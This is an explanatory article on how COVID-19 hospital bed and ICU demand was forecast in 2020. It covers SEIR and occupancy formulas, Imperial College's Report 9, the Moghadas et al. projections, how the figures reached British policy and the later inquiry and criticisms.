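# Forecasting hospital bed and ICU demand in the COVID-19 pandemic: the main projection models of 2020 and how they differ

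## How a forecast of hospital demand is made

Forecasts of hospital demand in the COVID-19 pandemic estimated how many hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators (machines that take over a patient's breathing) patients would need over the coming days, weeks or months. Universities, hospitals and government agencies built the models from March 2020 onward, mostly in a hurry. Nearly all of the models first forecast infections or deaths and then convert that forecast into the number of beds needed, although they look very different when written out.

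A hospital manager wants the second stage to forecast occupancy, the number of beds that COVID-19 patients fill on a given day. Occupancy can move in the opposite direction from admissions, the number of patients who arrive that day. A hospital with fewer arrivals today than yesterday still gets fuller if even fewer patients leave. Most models also count ward beds separately from beds in the intensive care unit (ICU), which treats the sickest patients, many of them on ventilators.

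### The need for forecasts in early 2020

Lombardy, the first Italian region with a large outbreak, has about 10 million inhabitants. Before the pandemic, it had about 720 ICU beds, 85% to 90% of which were full in a normal winter. *Critical Care Utilization for the COVID-19 Outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi, 2020) describes how the region's hospitals prepared 482 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients in 18 days, partly by cancelling non-urgent procedures. The number of patients in intensive care rose from 359 on 7 March to 1,381 on 3 April, in the regional data analysed in *COVID-19* (Ritter, Ott and colleagues, 2021). Total ICU capacity reached about 1,755 beds, but only by the middle of April, according to *A bivariate prediction approach for adapting the health care system response*.

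England used a few weeks' warning to expand its hospital capacity. *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, records that adult critical care beds in the National Health Service (NHS) rose from 3,670 on 20 March to 6,200 on 17 April. General beds available for COVID-19 patients rose from 12,600 to 53,700 in under four weeks, as hospitals postponed planned operations and sent home everyone fit to leave. Equipment came more slowly. The NHS had about 7,500 mechanical ventilators against a worst-case need of 25,000, which planners later cut to 18,000. Of the 8,300 extra ventilators the health department had bought by mid-May, 1,300 had arrived. Staff were even scarcer in some places. Imperial College London's Report 27, which modelled hospital capacity, found that nurses and junior doctors,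 along with beds, would have limited critical care.

*Estimated Demand for US Hospital Inpatient and Intensive Care Unit Beds* (Li, Rivers and colleagues, 2020) used data from Wuhan to estimate the demand US hospitals could face. At the peak in Wuhan, 2.6 of every 10,000 adults needed critical care on the same day. The United States had 2.8 ICU beds per 10,000 adults, and about a third of them were empty, so a similar outbreak would have required roughly three times as many ICU beds as were free.

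Waiting for the wards to fill before acting was therefore a poor plan, especially because the epidemic grew so fast. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before restrictions, faster than the five to seven days reported in most of the early literature. They also found that the effect of restrictions took about nine days to show in case counts, during which cases could grow eightfold. Bed occupancy responds even later. Li and colleagues report that the number of patients in hospital in Wuhan peaked about a month after the lockdown.

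Forecasts of bed demand had to start from case counts that everyone knew were incomplete. Lombardy's laboratories reached their testing capacity very early. In the UK, from 13 March, people with symptoms were tested only if they went on to need hospital care. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), American officials at every level were asking for models when the country had no established testing protocols.

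Overestimating demand also had a downside. Planned hospital activity in England was 24% lower in March 2020 than a year earlier, but COVID-19 patients never filled more than 29% of the general beds available for them.

### The first stage: how infections grow

The commonest tool for the first stage is the SEIR model, which sorts a population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed (recovered or dead). It descends from the simpler SIR model, without the exposed state, which Kermack and McKendrick first used in 1927, according to the Institute for Disease Modeling. Four equations give the daily flow from each state to the next. Writing $Z$ for the removed, because the usual letter $R$ also denotes the reproduction number, they are:

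$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \sigma E$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I$$

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \gamma I$$

$S$, $E$, $I$ and $Z$ are the numbers of people in the four states, $N$ is their sum, and $t$ is time in days. The contact rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were still susceptible. It depends on how often people meet and how easily the virus passes between them. The factor $S/N$ accounts for contact with people who are no longer susceptible. Exposed people become infectious at rate $\sigma$, so the exposed state lasts $1/\sigma$ days on average. Infectious people stop being infectious at rate $\gamma$, so the infectious period averages $1/\gamma$ days.

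The reproduction number $R$, the average number of people one infected person infects, follows directly. Someone who infects $\beta$ people a day for $1/\gamma$ days infects $\beta/\gamma$ people in all, or, once part of the population is immune,

$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{S}{N}$$

The value of $R$ at the start, when $S/N$ is close to 1, is the basic reproduction number $R_0$. With a contact rate $\beta$ of 0.5 a day and an infectious period of 5 days, $R_0$ is 2.5. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, $\beta$ drops to 0.375 and $R$ to about 1.9, so infections still grow, but more slowly. They shrink only when $R$ falls below 1, which in this example requires cutting contacts by more than 60%.

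In March 2020 modellers could observe neither $\beta$ nor $R$. They could observe, roughly, how fast cases were growing, and had to work backwards. Heng and Althaus (2020), in *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves*, give the exact relation for the early phase, in which $\Lambda$ is the daily growth rate:

$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{\Lambda}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\right)$$

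Doubling every three days means a $\Lambda$ of about 0.23 a day. For this same growth rate, the formula gives an $R_0$ of 2.5 if people spend two days exposed and three infectious, and 4.6 if they spend five days in each state. Using real estimates, Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day was compatible with values of $R_0$ from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much people transmit before they have symptoms.

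The ambiguity has very little effect on bed forecasts for the next week or two, since both versions reproduce the same growth. It matters a lot when estimating what a lockdown would achieve, because a 60% cut in contact halts growth if $R_0$ is 2.5, but a 78% cut is needed if it is 4.6. Two models could therefore forecast the same number of patients for the following week and very different numbers for May.

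Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) point out in *Wrong but Useful* that an SEIR epidemic declines only if the virus runs short of susceptible people or something lowers transmission. Even the worst-hit places in spring 2020 were far from running short of susceptible people, so the forecasts depended on the future path of $\beta$, and therefore on how people would behave. Modellers often took their contact rates from diary studies made in other countries and years, and Holmdahl and Buckee count these rates among the key sources of uncertainty.

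### The second stage: from infections to beds

To forecast hospital demand from daily infections, a modeller needs to know the share of infected people who go to hospital, the delay between infection and admission, and the length of stay. If a share $h$ of infected people enter hospital $d$ days after infection, then admissions on day $t$ are $A(t) = h \cdot i(t-d)$, where $i(t)$ is the number of new infections on day $t$. Models that start from deaths estimate admissions by dividing expected deaths by the share of patients who die and shifting the result back in time.

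Length of stay then turns admissions into occupancy. The patients in beds today are those who arrived today, plus those from yesterday who have not left, plus those from the day before, and so on:

$$O(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A(t-k)\, P(k)$$

$O(t)$ is occupancy on day $t$, $A(t-k)$ is the number of admissions $k$ days earlier, and $P(k)$ is the share of patients still in hospital $k$ days after they arrive. If every patient stays exactly $L$ days, $P(k)$ is 1 for the first $L$ days and 0 afterwards, and occupancy is the sum of the last $L$ days' admissions.

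Suppose a city has 1,000 new infections every day, and 4% of infected people go to hospital. That makes 40 admissions a day. A quarter of them, 10 patients, go to intensive care for 13 days, and the other 30 go to a ward for 10 days. Once as many patients leave each day as arrive, the city needs 10 × 13 = 130 ICU beds and 30 × 10 = 300 ward beds. At that point, a 20% increase in either the length of stay or the share of infected people admitted means 20% more beds are needed. These numbers are invented, and a fuller model also has to track patients who move between the ward and the ICU.

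An epidemic that doubles every three days is far from a steady state. On the day ICU admissions in this city first reach 10, daily admissions have been much lower for most of the previous fortnight, and the formula gives only about 46 occupied ICU beds. If infections then stopped growing and admissions stayed at 10 a day, occupancy would still climb from 46 to 130 over the next 12 days. Hospital managers who judged by the current numbers of patients and free beds could be badly misled.

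The effect of length of stay on bed demand also depends on whether admissions are rising or falling. On a day with 10 ICU admissions, lengthening the ICU stay from 13 days to 16 raises the need from 130 beds to 160 if admissions are steady, but only from 46 to 47 if they have been doubling every three days, because hardly any patients have been there long enough for the difference to show. If admissions are halving every two weeks, the longer stay raises the need by about a third, which is more than in the steady state. An error in length of stay can therefore go unnoticed in a forecast's first weeks and later make the forecast wrong about when beds will empty.

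Length of stay was hard to estimate for a related reason. Early in an outbreak, the patients who have already left hospital are disproportionately those with short stays, so their average stay is too low an estimate. Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, handled this in Dutch hospitals with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from survival analysis that also includes the time current patients have stayed so far. It gives the whole curve $P(k)$, which the occupancy formula requires.

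Conversion figures fitted in one region also transfer poorly to others. Ritter and colleagues fitted a version of the formula, with reported cases in place of infections, to three regions in the first weeks of the pandemic. In the best fit for Berlin, 6% of reported cases entered intensive care, six days after the test, and stayed 12 days. For Madrid it was 15%, after three days, for eight days, and for Lombardy 18%, with no delay, for three days. If daily cases hold steady, the formula multiplies them by the ICU share and the days of stay, so 100 new cases a day would mean 72 ICU beds in Berlin, 120 in Madrid and 54 in Lombardy. Three days seems too short for a typical ICU stay with COVID-19. The fitted numbers probably owe a good deal to how each region was testing. Where laboratories test mainly people who are already very ill, a larger share of reported cases enters intensive care, and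 sooner after the test.

Confirmed cases include only the infections that testing finds. If testing finds a constant fraction, the estimated growth rate is right and only the level is wrong, as Pellis and colleagues note. Holmdahl and Buckee stress that the fraction varied between places and over time, and they consider hospitalisations and deaths more reliable data for fitting models. Hospital counts can also be incomplete when capacity is short. Li and colleagues warn that Wuhan's figures for serious cases before mid-February reflect how many patients the system could diagnose and treat, not how many needed care.

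### Why small errors in growth become large errors in beds

Over 14 days, cases that double every three days multiply about 25-fold ($2^{14/3} \approx 25$), while cases that double every four days multiply about 11-fold. A one-day difference in the estimated doubling time, well within the measurement uncertainty of March 2020, therefore changes the projected growth in cases by more than a factor of two. In the invented city, 10 ICU admissions a day become either 254 or 113, and the ICU needs about 1,170 or 640 beds.

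In an extreme case, Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi made two projections of ICU admissions in Lombardy for 20 March, using data up to 7 March, when 556 patients had entered intensive care. A straight line gave about 869 admissions, and an exponential curve gave about 14,542. Neither curve is an absurd description of two weeks of data. They concluded that any substantial increase would overwhelm the region's ICUs and urged stronger containment, which seems a reasonable response to projections that differ by a factor of 17.

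*Forecasting critical care bed requirements for COVID-19 patients in England* (2020), from the Centre for the Mathematical Modelling of Infectious Diseases (CMMID) at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, put the doubling time at 7 days, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 41.4 days. Over two weeks, a 7-day doubling time produces a fourfold increase, while the ends of the interval produce a thirteenfold increase and a rise of about a quarter. The group's average forecasts of critical care beds needed on 31 March ranged from 1,931 to 4,364, depending on the length of stay and the share of admissions that had reached the database. Their combined intervals ran from 921 to 9,568. England had 4,123 adult critical care beds in January. Changing the median stay from 8 days to 10 changed the forecast by only about 12%, as expected during growth, while assuming that a fifth of admissions had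 gone unreported roughly doubled it.

### Metapopulations, fitted curves and Bayesian estimates

The plain SEIR equations assume that everyone in a country is equally likely to meet everyone else. A metapopulation model divides the country into linked local populations, such as counties, gives each its own SEIR equations, and moves people between them according to data on commuting or travel. The epidemic can then peak in one city when it has barely started in another. This matters for hospital planning because a free bed 500 kilometres away is of limited use. The model still assumes that people mix evenly within each local population. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* examines that assumption by comparing such models with an agent-based model, which simulates people one by one and takes more work. Smaller populations also have noisier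 data, and Johnson, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning*, observe that SEIR-type models suit large populations better than single hospitals and are sensitive to their starting conditions.

Curve fitting leaves out transmission altogether. The forecaster picks a mathematical shape, adjusts it until it runs through the past counts, and reads the future off the rest of the curve. Baas and colleagues used a Richards' curve, an S-shaped growth curve from biology, for cumulative admissions. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, it is

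$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

with $C(t)$ the total admissions up to day $t$, $K$ the final total, $k$ the speed of growth and $t_0$ the day on which daily admissions peak. For forecasts one to five days ahead, which is what the Dutch hospitals wanted, this works well and needs no data beyond the hospital's own. Over longer periods the shape itself becomes the forecast. An S-curve must flatten out, whatever people do, and it cannot produce a second wave. Before the peak, moreover, the data say little about $K$. Holmdahl and Buckee consider purely statistical methods generally unsuited to predicting when an epidemic will peak or whether it will return, and they place the original version of the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, in this class.

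Bayesian fitting is a way of estimating unknown quantities, and a modeller can combine it with any of these structures. It starts from a prior range for each unknown, for instance an infectious period somewhere between three and seven days, and weights each combination of values by how well it reproduces the observed data:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

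Here $\theta$ stands for all the unknowns together, $p(\theta)$ for the prior and $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$ for the probability of the observed counts if $\theta$ were true. The modeller then runs the model forward many times with values drawn from the weighted set, and the spread of the resulting bed curves shows how uncertain the forecast is. The forecast interval reflects only uncertainty in the quantities the modeller treated as unknown. If the equations are wrong, or if people change their behaviour in a way the model doesn't include, the true number can fall far outside the interval. Holmdahl and Buckee write that published intervals usually show just one kind of uncertainty, which can inflate confidence in the result.

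### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is what modelers expect to happen, while a scenario projection is what would happen under certain assumptions, such as a 25% fall in contact. The modelers may think those assumptions are unlikely to hold, or even hope to prevent them from coming true. Both are shown as a curve of beds needed over time, often calculated with the same equations, and newspapers in 2020 rarely distinguished between them.

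In *Potential short-term outcome of an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in Lombardy, Italy*, Guzzetta, Poletti and colleagues (2020) projected that 37,194 patients would need intensive care within three weeks, with a 95% credible interval from 22,250 to 67,632. Lombardy's ICUs never held more than about 1,400 patients at once that spring. The projection was not a forecast of actual demand, because it described the uncontrolled epidemic that the region's quarantine, in force since 8 March, was meant to stop. Its accuracy is almost impossible to check, since nobody observed that epidemic. One can only examine the assumptions and compare the early part of the curve with the days before the restrictions took hold. The worst-case figure of 25,000 ventilators for the NHS was also a projection of this kind. Planners used it to decide how much to buy, and it would be odd to fault them because demand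 stayed lower.

New rules can do little to change the number of patients who reach hospital in the coming week, because most of them have already caught the virus. Pellis and colleagues found that the average time from infection to hospital was at least nine days almost everywhere they looked. Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020) relied on this delay in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*. They assumed on 19 March that demand for care would keep growing at a similar rate for another two weeks despite the new distancing measures, and forecast between 87 and 726 new critical care patients a day by the end of the month. Further ahead, a bed forecast depends on infections that have not happened yet, and therefore on an assumption about behaviour, even if the forecasters don't state it. For example, a prediction made in mid-March that ICU demand would peak in late April depended on an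 assumption about how closely people would follow the rules in the first half of April.

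## The scenario simulations of March 2020: Imperial College and Moghadas et al.

Two scenario projections from early 2020 compared demand for intensive care with the number of existing beds. Imperial College London released one for Great Britain and the United States on 16 March. Researchers at York University in Toronto, Yale and elsewhere published the other, for the United States alone, on 3 April. Both groups first simulated an epidemic with no control measures, then varied how often people met. Without control measures, both projected that patients would need several times more ICU beds than hospitals had free.

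### How Report 9 simulated an epidemic

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the population person by person. Their program, later known as CovidSim, was modified from one the Imperial group had built about 15 years earlier to plan for an influenza pandemic.

*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), the lead author's evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, explains how the Imperial College model works. The program divides a map of the country into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people whose ages and households match the census. Each person belongs to a household, and some also belong to a school, university or workplace at a realistic commuting distance. Infectious people can infect others at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where they are more likely to meet people who live nearby. With the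 settings in Report 9, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

A plain SEIR model represents a school closure as a cut in the contact rate, and the modeller has to guess the size of that cut. CovidSim instead removes pupils' school contacts and adds some at home and in the neighbourhood. The modeller still has to guess, but about smaller and more concrete quantities, such as how much contact at home increases.

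Ferguson and colleagues set $R_0$ at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that symptoms appear 5.1 days after infection on average, and that the mean time from one person's infection to the infections they cause is 6.5 days. They also assumed that people with symptoms are 50% more infectious than people without, and that infectiousness varies widely between individuals, so a few people cause many of the infections. They set the start of the British epidemic by matching the 20 deaths reported by 14 March, because so little testing had been done that there were hardly any other data to match.

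### From infections to intensive care

Report 9 assumes that 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, on average five days after their symptoms start, and that 30% of those patients need critical care. Patients who need critical care stay 16 days, including 10 in the ICU, and half of them die. The others stay 8 days. The risks rise steeply with age. Among people with symptoms, 0.1% of children under ten need hospital care, compared with 27.3% of people over 80.

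These numbers varied greatly in quality. The admission rate and the 0.9% infection fatality rate came from an analysis of Chinese cases. The ICU share came from early reports by doctors in Britain, China and Italy, and Ferguson's group adopted it only on 14 March, after talking to NHS officials. Earlier British planning had assumed half as much demand for intensive care. The ten-day ICU stay came from clinical judgement.

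Together they mean that 1,000 infections produce 44 hospital patients, 13 of whom spend ten days each in intensive care. The unchecked British epidemic peaks at 180,000 ICU patients. With ten-day stays, that peak requires about 18,000 ICU admissions a day, and therefore about 1.4 million new infections a day, or one in fifty Britons.

### The measures and what they do to contact

Ferguson and colleagues tested five measures, alone and in combination, with these assumptions about behaviour:

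| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation: people with symptoms stay home for 7 days | Outside the household down 75%; within it unchanged | 70% |
| Household quarantine: everyone living with a symptomatic person stays home for 14 days | In the community down 75%; within the household doubled | 50% |
| Distancing of people over 70 | At work down 50%; elsewhere outside the home down 75%; within the household up 25% | 75% |
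| Distancing of everyone | In the community down 75%; at work down 25%; at school unchanged; within the household up 25% | All households |
| Closure of all schools and three quarters of universities | Within student families up 50%; in the community up 25% | Not applicable |

Nobody had measured these effects for COVID-19. In *Effect of NPIs*, an earlier paper for government advisers, the Imperial group had said it lacked the data to predict the effect of any single policy with much confidence. Ferguson's account of modelling a ban on mass gatherings shows how rough the inputs could be. For a paper in early March, he assumed that closing all venues for mass gatherings, including pubs and restaurants, would cut transmission outside home, school and work by 16%. He based this figure on a quick search for studies of how people spend their time and an assumption that crowded places are three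 times as risky as other activities. If bars and restaurants stayed open, the cut might be only about 5%, according to Imperial College London's *NPIs summary* (2020). Report 9 therefore gives mass gatherings very little weight.

### Projected demand against British and American capacity

Report 9 distinguishes two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves $R$ above 1, so that immunity builds up and the epidemic eventually burns out. Suppression pushes $R$ below 1 and holds it there until a vaccine arrives. Ferguson and colleagues compared both with a British surge capacity, the number of ICU beds hospitals could open in an emergency, of about 5,000. For an $R_0$ of 2.4 they projected:

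| Policy in Great Britain | Peak ICU beds needed | Multiple of surge capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 180,000 | 36 |
| *Mitigation, for three months* | | |
| School and university closure | 156,000 | 31 |
| Case isolation | 122,000 | 24 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 85,000 | 17 |
| The same, plus distancing of over-70s (for four months) | 61,000 | 12 |
| Case isolation, quarantine and distancing of everyone | 123,000 | 25 |
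| *Suppression, switched on and off over two years* | | |
| Case isolation, quarantine and distancing of everyone | 11,000 | 2.2 |
| Case isolation, distancing of everyone and closures | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| All four measures | 1,800 | 0.4 |

Ferguson and colleagues assume that measures start after 100 ICU cases in the mitigation rows and after 100 new ICU cases in a week in the suppression rows. They write that demand under the best mitigation policy would exceed surge capacity at least eightfold, on their more optimistic assumption about critical care. The figures in their table come to about twelvefold.

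General distancing for three months produces a higher peak than isolation and quarantine without it. Few people catch the virus and become immune during those months, so when the measures end the epidemic starts again with most people still susceptible. Waiting for 3,000 ICU cases before starting lowers the peak from 123,000 beds to 89,000, because more people have already had the virus by then. A government would therefore want to act fairly late if it chose mitigation, but as early as possible if it chose suppression.

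For the United States, Ferguson and colleagues published ratios and a graph, but no table of bed numbers. As in Britain, demand for ICU beds would be more than 30 times the maximum supply in an unchecked epidemic and at least eight times that supply under the best mitigation policy. They projected 2.2 million American deaths without any measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation, compared with 510,000 and about 250,000 in Britain.

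In the suppression scenarios, distancing and closures begin across the country when the number of new ICU cases in a week passes a threshold, between 60 and 400, and stop when it falls to a quarter of that threshold. Case isolation and quarantine continue throughout. Ferguson and colleagues used ICU cases as the trigger because hospitals were testing their sickest patients most thoroughly.

The threshold has to be low because patients keep arriving for two to three weeks after the measures start. If ICU admissions double every five days, the slowest growth the group considered, 200 a week would grow to about 1,400 after two weeks and 3,700 after three. With ten-day stays, those rates would eventually fill between 2,000 and 5,300 beds. Report 9 puts the highest safe threshold at 200 a week if $R_0$ is 2.6, which is consistent with this rough estimate. Under the full package at an $R_0$ of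 2.4, distancing would be in force for about three quarters of the two years.

The strategies differ greatly in how much their results depend on $R_0$. Under mitigation, bed demand exceeds capacity at every value between 2.0 and 2.6. With isolation, quarantine and general distancing but no school closures, peak demand is 3,500 beds if $R_0$ is 2.0, 7,700 if it is 2.2 and 16,000 if it is 2.6. Whether Britain could keep its schools open therefore depended on a difference in $R_0$ that nobody could measure in March.

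### Moghadas et al.: self-isolation in the United States

Moghadas, Shoukat and colleagues (2020), in *Projecting hospital utilization during the COVID-19 outbreaks in the United States*, asked the narrower question of how much it would help if people with mild symptoms stayed at home. They used a compartment model with four age groups (0–19, 20–49, 50–64 and 65 or older) and contact rates between the groups taken from surveys. In the model, infected people develop symptoms after 5.2 days and are infectious for 4.6 days. Ward patients who recover stay 10 days and ICU patients 13.25. They ran the model 100 times with varying inputs for an $R_0$ of 2.5, and again for an $R_0$ of 2.

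The United States had 97,776 ICU beds, of which 65% were normally occupied, leaving 34,222 free. The last two columns of the table below compare the projected peak with those free beds.

| Mild cases who self-isolate | Peak ICU beds, $R_0$ = 2.5 | Peak ICU beds, $R_0$ = 2 | Multiple of free beds, $R_0$ = 2.5 | Multiple of free beds, $R_0$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 293,520 | 150,940 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
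| 5%, after 48 hours | 284,688 | 132,554 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 20%, after 48 hours | 221,641 | 104,033 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 20%, after 24 hours | 151,028 | 40,128 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Isolation also delays the peak, by 12 weeks if $R_0$ is 2.5 and 20% of people with mild symptoms isolate after a day. To bring peak demand down to the number of free beds, 85% would have to isolate within a day, which Moghadas and colleagues thought might be unrealistic. If $R_0$ is 2, 24% would be enough.

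Some of these effects look too large. When 5% of mild cases isolate after 24 hours instead of 48, the projected peak at an $R_0$ of 2.5 falls 19%, from 284,688 beds to 230,427. In the model, mild cases are 80% of the total and half as infectious as severe ones, so they cause roughly two thirds of transmission. If 5% of them isolate a day sooner, that should prevent less than 1% of transmission. Moghadas and colleagues also assumed that most severely ill people isolate within a day, which may account for part of the effect. The projected peaks without isolation don't have this problem and are probably more reliable.

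The model also leaves out infection from people without symptoms. Moghadas and colleagues acknowledge that isolating only the visibly ill would achieve much less if people without symptoms spread the virus. Report 9 includes this kind of transmission and assumes that a third of infections never cause symptoms.

Moghadas and colleagues project a peak demand per head for the United States that is about a third of Report 9's for Britain, although the values of $R_0$ are nearly the same. Britain's older population and more compact epidemic explain some of the gap. Moghadas and colleagues also have 69% of people catching the virus, against 81% in Report 9. The threefold difference between two careful studies gives a fair idea of how uncertain the level of demand was. Both still found that patients in an unchecked epidemic would need far more ICU beds than were free.

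### What can be checked afterwards

Governments can use models like these to judge whether hospitals could cope under a given policy and which policies would help most, but a hospital can't use them to predict how many beds it will need on 10 April. Like the projection of an uncontrolled epidemic in Lombardy, the projections of 180,000 ICU beds and 510,000 deaths can't be checked against later counts, because people in Britain changed their behaviour within days of the report. The American projections couldn't be checked this way either once people there began to keep apart.

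The inputs can be compared with later data, however, and Ferguson does so in his statement. Although he is defending his own work, he concedes several differences. About 3% of infected people in Britain's first wave went to hospital, rather than the 4.4% assumed in the model. ICU stays were substantially shorter than the assumed ten days, perhaps partly because hospitals under pressure were selective about whom they treated. Many people died in care homes and private homes, whereas in the model everyone who is severely ill goes to hospital.

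Other errors made the projections too low. The epidemic was further advanced than the group thought, and by 22 March Britain had passed the highest threshold in the suppression scenarios, 400 ICU admissions in a week. In a further statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, near the fast end of the range in Report 9, and his group later estimated $R_0$ at 2.8 to 3. With $R_0$ that high, only the most intensive package could bring $R$ below 1. As a result, the suppression scenarios underestimated deaths in the first wave and overestimated peak ICU occupancy.

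These corrections do not overturn the case against mitigation. Bed demand is proportional to the share of infected people admitted, so with 3% instead of 4.4%, the best mitigation policy would need about 42,000 ICU beds instead of 61,000. If ICU stays were also half as long, it would need 21,000, still four times surge capacity.

### How the figures reached British policy

The Imperial results reached ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired the group. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, collected work from several universities.

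The main finding of Report 9 was available within government two weeks before publication. On 3 March SAGE looked at mitigation models that Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had produced independently. A summary paper for that meeting warned that, in the worst case, demand for beds would greatly exceed supply however much mitigation reduced it. SAGE also agreed in principle that the NHS should base its worst-case planning on severity estimates from a working group that had met at Imperial two days earlier, but mitigation remained the policy.

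Ferguson recalls that officials seemed to treat the projections as unlikely to come true. On 10 March he asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. On 13 March he asked the NHS representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any mitigation scenario, even with extra beds. They told him plainly that they could not, which no one from the NHS had said at a SAGE meeting before. The next day his group prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, which he believes a meeting of senior ministers saw on 15 March. SAGE advised much stricter measures on 16 March. The government announced restrictions that week, said on 18 March that schools would close, and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

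Report 9, published at 5 pm on 16 March, stated that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". Ferguson says he thought the government had in essence already decided this the day before. The numbers behind the report influenced British policy, but so did the answer from the NHS and the first data from intensive care units, which showed that the epidemic was further along than anyone had assumed. The popular account, in which the report alone reversed policy overnight, is therefore too simple.

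The effect on hospital capacity is harder to trace. NHS planners were already working from the worst-case estimates, but Ferguson had the impression that preparations reached the necessary pace only after 13 March. Even a fast expansion could not have made mitigation workable, because the most effective mitigation strategy needed about twelve times the surge capacity assumed in Report 9.

Planners needed different scenarios once the lockdown was in place. Imperial College London's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020), dated 25 March, used the same simulation, and SPI-M-O (2020) combined Imperial's results with those of Warwick and a joint Exeter and Bristol group. The UK government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020) put hospital cases at 320,000 by September in the reasonable worst case, which assumed poor compliance with the rules. The *Reasonable Worst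 Case Planning Scenario* (2020), which SAGE agreed on 29 March, paired a reasonable worst case with an optimistic one and described both to departments as "scenarios, not predictions". CovidSim was too slow to refit easily to new data, and the Imperial group used a simpler model fitted to hospital counts for routine projections.

### The findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett reported on the government's decisions in November 2025 and criticised ministers much more than modellers. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under sustained pressure and that its modelling group had played a vital role. Of the weaknesses she identified, the most relevant to the models was in how the advisory groups worked together. Graham Medley, co-chair of the modelling group, SPI-M-O, told her that it had at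 first had no links with the group of behavioural scientists. These were the colleagues the modellers most needed, because the table of contact reductions in Report 9 consists almost entirely of assumptions about behaviour.

Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month". According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, she found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in the worst case, but failed to act urgently. The inquiry's best-known finding is that starting the lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48%, by 1 July (BMA, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). Hallett added that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

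The estimate that locking down a week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives came from modelling by Ferguson's team. According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as established fact. They have a point, since the figure is a scenario projection about the past and nobody can observe an England that locked down a week earlier. But its size is reasonable. Infections that double every four days more than triple in a week, and even if the measures of 16 March had already slowed the growth considerably, a week's delay could plausibly have doubled the deaths. The suggestion that Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether is more doubtful, because Ferguson's later estimates put $R_0$ close to 3, which leaves very little room for milder measures.

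### Criticisms of the code and the assumptions

When Report 9 appeared, nobody outside the group could inspect the code behind it. The government's web page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (2020), carried a warning that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Ferguson describes the original code as "relatively monolithic". Microsoft and GitHub helped the group restructure it. The group published the new version in April and later released the settings needed to repeat the report's calculations.

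Outsiders could then test whether the program produced the published tables. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for this purpose. The files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns the code behind a paper. Ferguson says other groups have also reproduced the results. This answers the suspicion that the numbers resulted from bad programming, but it doesn't show that the assumptions were right, because rerunning the code doesn't test them.

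Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al., “Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions (NPIs)”*, criticized the model's structure. They build similar simulations themselves, and they asked why epidemiologists were still using programs 15 to 20 years old. They argued that CovidSim simplifies social contact so much that its general conclusions resemble those of an ordinary compartment model. Ferguson more or less agrees. His group later repeated the British analysis with a compartment model and got almost identical results. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, found much the same with their own age-structured model in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital*. The agreement between models makes the elaborate simulation look somewhat unnecessary, but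 it also makes the main result more credible, since it doesn't depend on the details of one program.

Eubank and colleagues were also sceptical about switching measures on and off, which requires officials to react at once when ICU cases pass a threshold and to lift restrictions knowing that many people will then fall ill. They considered the group's other assumptions reasonable.

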